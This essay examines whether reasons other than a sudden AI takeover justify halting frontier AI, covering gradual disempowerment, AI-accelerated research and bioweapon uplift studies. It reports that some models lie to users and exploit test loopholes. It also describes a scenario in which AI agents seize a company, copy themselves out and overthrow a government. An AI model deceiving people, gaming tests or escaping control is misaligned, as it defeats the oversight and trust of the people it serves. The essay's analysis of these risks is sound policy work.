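# Reasons to halt frontier AI that do not depend on a sudden AI takeover

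## What a halt is, and what the fear of sudden takeover contributes to the case for one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. A halt is any rule that stops frontier AI from advancing. Some halts are moratoriums, which end on a set date or when a stated requirement, the exit condition, is met. Others are prohibitions, which have no planned end and usually cover one kind of system, most often superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A use restriction is milder than a halt because it governs only who may release or use a model and for what, so companies can still train the next one.

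Many of the people who call for a halt fear a sudden takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity within days to months, with too little warning for anyone to respond. Other people worry about frontier AI for reasons that have little to do with takeover, such as lost jobs, engineered pandemics, dictatorship, war and higher local electricity bills. It is hard to tell whether any of these reasons can justify a halt without the fear of takeover, because anyone who accepts the takeover argument already has answers to several difficult questions that others must answer separately.

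### From the data center to the user

Companies train frontier models in data centers, on thousands of specialized chips. Instead of writing a model's behavior by hand, engineers set up a network with hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automated process then changes the weights repeatedly until the network does well on enormous quantities of text and on practice tasks. The total number of arithmetic operations in this process is the training compute, counted in FLOP. A model's ability also depends on its algorithms, and researchers keep finding ones that get more out of the same compute.

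Before releasing a finished model, an AI company tests it and uses it internally, often to help build its successor. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. A company can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, which lets it still alter the model or cut off a customer. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

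Lawmakers can intervene at any of these stages. The earliest intervention is to stop the building of data centers, which limits how many chips developers will have in future. This measure is imprecise, because data centers also run existing models and software unrelated to AI, and companies can keep training in the ones they already own.

A limit on training compute is more precise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models with published weights, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The cap would therefore forbid new training on a scale that companies had already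 passed by 2025, though people could keep using existing models. A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, because 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model each year, so the draft also forbids research that advances toward superintelligence.

Lawmakers can instead ban a kind of system, such as superintelligence, and leave regulators to decide which projects would produce it. This directly targets the systems people worry about, but regulators would have to identify those projects before anyone had built a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities.

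The latest-stage intervention is a ban on releasing new models outside the company. It stops the public from getting more advanced models but doesn't stop the company from developing them internally, so it sits on the border between a halt and a use restriction. The choice of stage depends largely on whether the harm comes from a model's existence or its use.

### The sudden-takeover argument

The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Scher and colleagues briefly state the reasoning behind it.

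The fear of a sudden takeover starts from the way companies train models. Because the training process sets the weights, no engineer can install a particular goal in a model, and no one can say with certainty how it would act in circumstances unlike its training. Models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and some already lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tests, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Companies also use AI to do AI research. Once AI systems do most of that research, each generation could speed up work on the next, and the step from roughly human ability to far beyond it might take months or a few years. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would then have a motive to disempower people (to keep them from building a rival, for instance) and the ability to do it. It could cause human extinction deliberately or as a side effect.

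Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, described a concrete version of a sudden takeover in November 2026. In Häggström's summary (2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*), a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains control of that company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government. According to Patel, who interviewed him (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that an AI powerful enough to do this could exist within a year if nobody slows down, and believes that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. He puts the chance of an actual takeover in the next year lower, at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

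Four features of this argument matter most for the policy debate. First, the harm is extreme, so even a modest probability is enough to justify drastic action. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. Second, there is no warning, so governments cannot wait for clear signs of trouble. Third, there is no second chance, so they cannot learn to regulate the technology by trial and error, as they usually do. Fourth, there is no safe developer. Yudkowsky and Soares apply their claim to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", a phrase that appears in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. If they are right, licensing only the careful companies is pointless.

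Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, regards these claims as unsettled. But anyone who accepts the four features has accepted most of the case for a halt before considering any statute.

### Five questions for any other reason

Scher and colleagues list mass automation, war, misuse and extreme concentrations of power among the dangers of advanced AI, but say humanity can probably survive them. They describe a halt as primarily a response to misaligned AI and takeover. They add that it would also be an effective tool against unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, so people who don't fear misalignment might support it too.

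That is true, but effectiveness alone doesn't justify a halt, just as it doesn't justify closing every road to prevent traffic deaths. Someone who wants a halt for a reason other than takeover has to answer five questions.

1. Is the harm grave enough? A halt forgoes whatever good the next models would do, in medicine for example, and it does so for everyone. Extinction outweighs that cost at almost any probability. A higher electricity bill has to meet a much stricter comparison.

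2. Does the harm require models stronger than today's? A halt stops the frontier from advancing and leaves existing models in use. If those models can already do the damage, the halt comes too late to prevent it. Takeover passes easily here, since its supporters are worried about systems that do not exist yet.

3. Is the harm irreversible, or is there a deadline? Governments can compensate people and repeal bad laws. They can't undo an extinction or recall published weights. A harm that people can reverse may still have a deadline, if the means of reversing it will disappear after a certain date.

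4. Do narrower measures fail? Candidates include licensing, liability, security rules, taxes and use restrictions. The absence of warning and of any safe developer disposes of most of them in the takeover case. For other harms somebody has to go through the candidates and show why each falls short.

5. Would a halt reduce the harm without making it worse? Here even the takeover argument needs help. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is why they insist on global coverage. They also admit that their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian power and would risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. If the alternative is extinction, those are tolerable costs. If the fear is authoritarian power in the first place, they go to the heart of the matter.

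### Deleting a premise

People who propose a halt often believe more than their proposal requires. A claim is a needed premise if the argument for the proposal fails without it, and a held premise if the proposers believe it but the argument doesn't depend on it. A reader can tell which kind a claim is by removing it and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

The takeover argument itself makes a good example. In outline:

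- (a) Companies are on course to build superintelligence.
- (b) Nobody knows how to build one that reliably does what people intend.
- (c) A superintelligence that does not do what people intend would take control from humanity permanently.
- (d) It would do so within days to months, without warning.
- Conclusion: governments should prevent companies from building superintelligence until someone solves the problem in (b).

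The conclusion follows even without (d), the premise that the takeover would be sudden, because a permanent loss of control is just as permanent if it takes thirty years. People who argue for this conclusion may believe (d), but their argument doesn't need it.

But without (d), it is harder to argue that governments should stop companies now, before any sign of trouble. A critic can reply that a slow takeover would leave time to notice it and halt later. The advocate of halting then needs another reason not to wait: perhaps people would misread the signs, or by the time they understood them would depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, need not coincide with a visible takeover. He expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course.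 If so, even a slow process could have an early deadline that is hard to see.

If we restore (d) and delete (c) instead, the conclusion no longer follows. Claims (a) and (b) describe very capable software that does not always do what people want, which is a reason to repair or restrict it. Without (c), claim (d) has nothing to describe. To argue for a halt, the advocate must then cite some other harm.

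There are two ways to reject sudden takeover. Someone can reject only the suddenness and still fear that humans will slowly lose control of AI systems, meaning that they can no longer correct or stop them. Rejecting AI takeover altogether leaves the harms that people inflict on one another using AI and those that come from its spread through the economy. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, remains a concern in the first case. Whether it remains one in the second depends on whether "takeover" includes a process in which no AI system ever seizes anything.

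The test works on only one argument at a time. A campaigner with two complete arguments for the same law could lose a needed premise of either one and still have a case.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

Setting sudden takeover aside in this way is only a method for finding out how much the other reasons can support. Nobody has refuted the takeover argument, and evidence from the autumn of 2026 made one part of it, AI speeding up AI research, considerably harder to dismiss.

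The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff at Anthropic, a leading developer. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration.

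The doubling is a central estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low.

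Even so, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that a doubling in the growth rate of capability implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labor. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) Cotra models capability as training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If capability grows twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips is unchanged, output rises only with the square root of labor, so labor must have sped up four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The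 model is very simple and Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but if the speed-up makes further speed-ups possible, the next doubling could come quickly.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, changed its predictions within days. In that scenario, AI automates AI research during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's numbers that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this, roughly, as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team if it could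 have only one of them. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Other informed people expect a slower course. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. In a debate that Patel hosted in late November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

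These dates also matter to people who do not fear a takeover. A legislature may need years to write a licensing law or rebuild unemployment insurance, and a measure narrower than a halt that would work by 2032 would come too late for a harm that arrives in 2028. But METR measured how fast one company's models improve on well-specified tasks. Employers, armies and criminals adopt new models at different speeds, so the deadline for each harm needs its own evidence.

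## Halting because people could lose influence gradually

Of the alternatives to sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment is the most similar to it, because people permanently lose control of their future in both. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which they presented later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They assume that AI improves step by step and that no AI systems conspire against anyone. In their scenario, people still end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which they think could plausibly end in extinction.

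### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments do roughly what people want partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. They put more weight on the fact that institutions can't run without people's labor, spending, taxes and consent. This has always been true, so it is hard to notice how much depends on it.

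In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People spend what they earn from work, so businesses that want their money have to make things they want. If AI does the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to meet workers' needs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but AI may take over the complex ones too. Competition speeds up the change, because a firm that has a person check every decision loses business to one that doesn't. The change also speeds up when people stop training for occupations they expect AI to take over.

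Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who depended on an educated workforce and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes, tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and automated its police would need its people even less. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a windfall. But oil is only a rough comparison, because Norway, like every state so far, still needs its people to work, administer the country and defend it.

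In culture, people have been protected because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it usually disappeared with them. AI systems can now write and recommend material, and may become a large part of its audience, so a harmful idea could outlive its human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small, early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models produce the same character.

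These three systems can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the systems can just as easily do harm. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that let it replace more. Repairing one system can also weaken another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that many citizens would end up as something like full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to press the government for larger payments.

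This loss of influence could vary in severity. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### Why obedient AI is not enough

Suppose engineers completely solve the problem behind the takeover argument, so that AI reliably does what its users intend. A company's AI then pursues the company's profits, a ministry's AI pursues the ministry's targets, and each citizen's AI serves that citizen's interests. A manager who would like to keep her staff asks her AI for advice, and it truthfully answers that her competitors have let theirs go and that she will go bankrupt if she doesn't do the same. People have then lost a little influence that none of them chose to give up, even though every system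 worked as intended.

Perhaps everyone's AI assistants could negotiate a way out. One co-author considers this an open question, which depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. For example, AI diplomats sent by cities in an arms race might settle the dispute or invent more sophisticated threats.

The risk also depends on whom the AI obeys. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up merely approving decisions that the AI makes. If the systems serve the president personally, the danger is instead that the president will deliberately use them to seize power.

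### What turns the diagnosis into a case for a halt

Kulveit and colleagues don't call for a halt. They suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, taxing revenue from AI and building faster democratic processes. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of human influence. An advocate would need at least two more premises to argue from the lack of a plan to a halt.

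One argument for halting is that competition undermines partial measures. Rules that keep people involved reduce the money AI can make, and the more they reduce it, the more firms gain by evading them. A country that enforces such rules strictly may fall behind one that doesn't. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal and another of the paper's co-authors, goes further in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, an early 2026 essay, arguing that competition will push people to delegate even to AI they distrust. He compares AI to a button that pays whoever presses it a million dollars and warms the planet by a fraction of a degree, so the presser gets all the money but bears very little of the harm.

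A halt gives up more money than an oversight rule does, so it creates a stronger temptation to cheat. This is a problem for advocates who argue that oversight rules would fail because people profit from breaking them. Their best reply is that a halt involves far fewer people to police. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they need large quantities of specialized chips. An oversight rule would have to cover delegation to AI in every office, and an inspector would have to judge whether the person who approved a decision really made it. A halt is therefore easier to enforce, but no easier for rival governments to agree on.

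The other premise is that dependence eventually becomes too deep to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic means to restore it, and cautions that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to this. People depend heavily on electricity, for example, but can still regulate it. An advocate of a halt has to show that AI would also destroy the means of recovery, such as the skills to do without AI and the political standing to demand a change.

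If the means of recovery do disappear, people must use them before then, but they could use them for something milder than a halt. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a tax on AI use, which it urges governments to pass before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The deadline is a reason to act early, but it favors a halt over a tax only if competition would make the tax ineffective.

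It is also unclear when a halt on these grounds should end. A halt motivated by fear of misaligned AI can end once researchers know how to align it. Alignment would not be enough to end a halt meant to prevent a gradual loss of influence, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. If the halt had to last until someone did, it could easily become permanent.

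### Krueger's case for stopping now

Krueger himself calls for an indefinite global pause in *Stop AI*, an essay from April 2026. He says that mass job loss, authoritarian power or the destruction of democracy would be serious enough to justify one even without any risk of extinction, but he does not argue for this in detail. In a follow-up essay from June 2026, he argues that governments should stop AI now instead of waiting for clearer danger, and compares AI development to a runaway train heading toward a cliff in fog.

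Much of that essay's argument relies on sudden progress. Krueger argues that the smooth trends researchers extrapolate don't measure what people care about, and that a better learning algorithm could quickly turn AI from a useful tool that needs supervision into something nobody is sure they can stop. AI agents might also start rapidly acquiring energy and other physical resources. And because no one knows which abilities are dangerous, tests for the obvious ones could miss the dangerous ones. These points are much weaker if progress is slow and visible, because people could see dangers sooner and would have more time to stop.

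Two other claims in the essay still hold, and neither needs a sudden jump. Krueger points out that stopping takes time, because the US government has to decide to do it, reach an agreement with China, and then bring in the rest of the world. He also argues that stopping gets harder every day, as AI companies grow richer, manufacturers produce more chips, and society builds AI into its infrastructure. Together, these claims imply that a government that waits for unmistakable harm may no longer be able to act.

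But these two claims only give a deadline for stopping, without explaining what goes wrong if AI development continues. Gradual disempowerment can provide that explanation, but the June essay mentions it only in a footnote, so a reader has to combine the two works to get a gradual case for stopping now. The weakest part of that case is the claim that stopping gets harder faster than people learn about the danger. Krueger doesn't estimate either rate, and although growing dependence makes a halt harder, visible harm could also make it more popular.

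### Would owners of capital keep control?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate threat. He argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own companies, land and shares, and capable AI can invest the proceeds for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax the income and hand it to people. As long as people hold the money, they also decide which culture sells. Many people might lose out to other people, but Davidson sees little reason why the heads of governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power too, since they are a small group with truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that a loss of power by all humans, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration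 of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

His argument shows that losing wages doesn't by itself mean losing control, but it leaves open whether ownership would last. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners can lose ground this way without having anything confiscated. If people's capital grows by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 10%, after 30 years they are more than four times as rich, but their share of the total has fallen by three quarters. For all humans to lose in this way, the rest of the capital would have to belong to AI systems, or to companies that no person really directs. The law doesn't allow AI to own property today, and whether it ever will is one of the main points in dispute. Ownership also depends on a state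 willing to enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that the state will need the owners less and less.

Davidson's claim that the scenario reduces to other threats affects the choice of remedy more than the reason for considering a halt, since people could still lose all their influence, even if they lost it to a thousand shareholders. If the problem is narrow ownership, spreading ownership more widely might solve it without stopping AI.

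Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better evidence and AI to help. According to the paper, the gradual loss of influence erodes people's ability to respond. Davidson tried to write the most convincing story of how this could happen. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI that doesn't seek power but serves its users imperfectly. Customers prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and treat warnings from the minority who disagree as attacks. He found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

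### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

Matthew Barnett accepts much of the prediction but questions whether the outcome would be a disaster. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a forum post that announced the paper, he also cites the aristocracy, which lost power as a class although individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse and nearly everyone else lived better. He argues that humans could likewise prosper by trading with AI systems that have their own goals, and that those systems might deserve moral consideration too. He expects people to live off property as retirees do. He adds that any individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet the law protects them.

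Other forum users asked what people could offer in trade once machines did everything better, and whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. The objection about law is stronger. Laws protect weak individuals today in a society whose courts and police are staffed by people who also want protection for themselves. Barnett has to assume that these protections would survive a change that Kulveit and colleagues say would remove much of what supports them.

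Still, he identifies a real gap in the case for a halt. Relative disempowerment with rising living standards is a much smaller harm than extinction, and some people would accept it in exchange for cures and wealth. Anyone who wants a halt on this ground must either show that relative disempowerment tends to become absolute or persuade people that self-government is worth more than what they would give up for it.

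### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection to the prediction in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it, so in their scenario a whole society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects the prospect of very advanced AI to provoke political movements and conflict well before the technology arrives, and he thinks this could redirect or reverse the process.

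The paper does discuss resistance and gives reasons to expect it to fail, so Jedlička overstates the omission. But his criticism points to a tension in the case for a halt. A worldwide halt would itself be an enormous act of resistance, so its advocates must believe that people can organize one now but could not organize something narrower later. Those beliefs are consistent if people are gradually losing political power, which makes it important to find out whether that is happening.

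### Attempts to measure the process

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, concerns individuals. It used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, Claude wrote a person's romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and specified what time to send them. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

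Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the mix of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits the prediction that people will hand over judgment willingly, but someone who takes bad romantic advice from a chatbot still has influence over society, because they can vote, earn a living and sue the government.

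In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) count the groups that can settle a collective decision, which they call decisive coalitions, and examine how small those groups can be and who belongs to them. On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, which makes ten possible groups of three, all of them human. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the ten groups is entirely human. The AI systems can't decide anything alone, but people can now act without them only if all three agree.

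AI can also reduce human influence without holding a seat, by choosing which options reach the people who vote. In this model, the process ends when a single smallest group decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military decisions, along with regular checks on whether people could take back control. They don't recommend a halt, and they haven't shown how far any actual institution has moved toward the end state.

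Other proposals rely on how widely AI is used, which is hard to interpret even though it is easy to count. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that programmers who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. One component compares the diversity of AI-made culture with that of human culture, and it reaches its maximum whenever AI's output is at least as varied as ours. That component could therefore be at its maximum even if people had no say in their culture. The index relies on its other components, such as the share of social time people spend with other people, to detect that loss of influence.

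*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how an economy might stop relying on workers' savings to finance investment. In the model, this reliance starts to fall once the present value of the expected benefits of reducing it exceeds the costs. Because expectations drive the change, it could begin while workers still have plenty to save. If real economies behave this way, current incomes would be a poor warning sign of the shift. But this result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence that the shift has started.

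### The models that already exist

None of these measurements shows how capable AI must be before people lose influence for good, and whether a halt on training would prevent that loss depends on the answer. Under such a halt, companies could still put existing models into more offices, courts and police departments, and the damage Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from AI spreading through society. Krueger writes in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that one version of the process "can happen even with stupid AI" and may already be under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics.

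A training halt would still help if people remain necessary until AI can do nearly everything they do. Kulveit and colleagues' worst predictions are about AI that outcompetes people in almost every role. A halt might prevent that but allow a milder loss of influence to continue. How much milder depends on how many jobs existing models could take over once companies reorganized around them, which nobody knows.

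Krueger has suggested that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, this would also limit how widely they could use their existing models over time. A commenter on *Stop AI* objected that this means dismantling the entire supply chain for computing power, and feared that society would lose the ability to advance technologically at all.

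## Halting to prevent biological and other catastrophic misuse

An AI model could help someone start a pandemic by following their instructions, even if it had no goals of its own. A model that obeyed its users perfectly would still pose this risk.

Making a dangerous virus takes skills that few people have, and hardly anyone who has them wants to commit mass murder. Suppose that 10,000 people have the skills and that one in a million of them would make an attempt in a given year. The world could then expect one attempt a century. If AI gave the same ability to a million people with the same rate of murderous intent, the world could expect one attempt a year. Nobody knows the real figures, but this is why people worry about more people gaining the ability, even if almost all of them are harmless.

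Attackers also have an advantage in biology. A contagious virus spreads by itself, while defenders have to notice it, develop a vaccine, test it and deliver billions of doses. The first approvals of fully tested Covid-19 vaccines came about eleven months after the genome was published, which was a record, but well over a million people had died by then. A mistake about an AI model can be just as hard to correct once a company has published the model's weights or a thief has copied them.

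Advocates of a halt conclude that governments should stop developers before they build a model that would enable many people to commit mass killings. Scher and colleagues expect that humanity would survive such an attack, but the harm would still be grave enough to warrant seriously considering a halt. Covid-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts, and an attacker could choose a deadlier pathogen.

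The argument depends on uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other available tools allow. A model that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine provides no uplift.

### Exams and desk work

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out openly hazardous material. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0%, which was higher than every expert who had taken the test. (Experts often answered only some of the questions.)

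These scores measure what a model knows, but a beginner may not know what to ask it or when to doubt the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. But ten people did all the written tests, and everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

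Testing whether a model helps people plan an attack is closer to the real concern than testing whether it helps them answer questions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had people with a little relevant training write plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, another had a model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

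### Novices in the laboratory

A good plan is useless to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI assistance with hands-on lab work, run for the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks, without instruction, on tasks that modeled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading AI models with their safety filters turned off.

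Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered people's chances or more than doubled them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

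So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the stages into one project, none of which the trial required.

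Some readers took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't easily write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on part. But the notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. Many of the others had followed bad advice from a model.

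The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also doubt that inexperience offers much protection (*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, 2026). They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks but needs years to develop the judgment to solve unfamiliar problems. They think the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills.

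A large uplift in a trial might not produce an equally large rise in attacks, since an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and the will to attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. But if the yearly chance of an outbreak that killed ten million people doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected toll would still rise by 100,000 deaths a year.

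### Developers' safeguards

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level in 2025, partly because its own trials had found notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons. Zhang and colleagues, who report this, warn that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described a model that passes queries on some risky topics to a weaker one. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those queries were harmless. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such false alarms, but continued to bar virology and toxicology work that could be used for good or harm.

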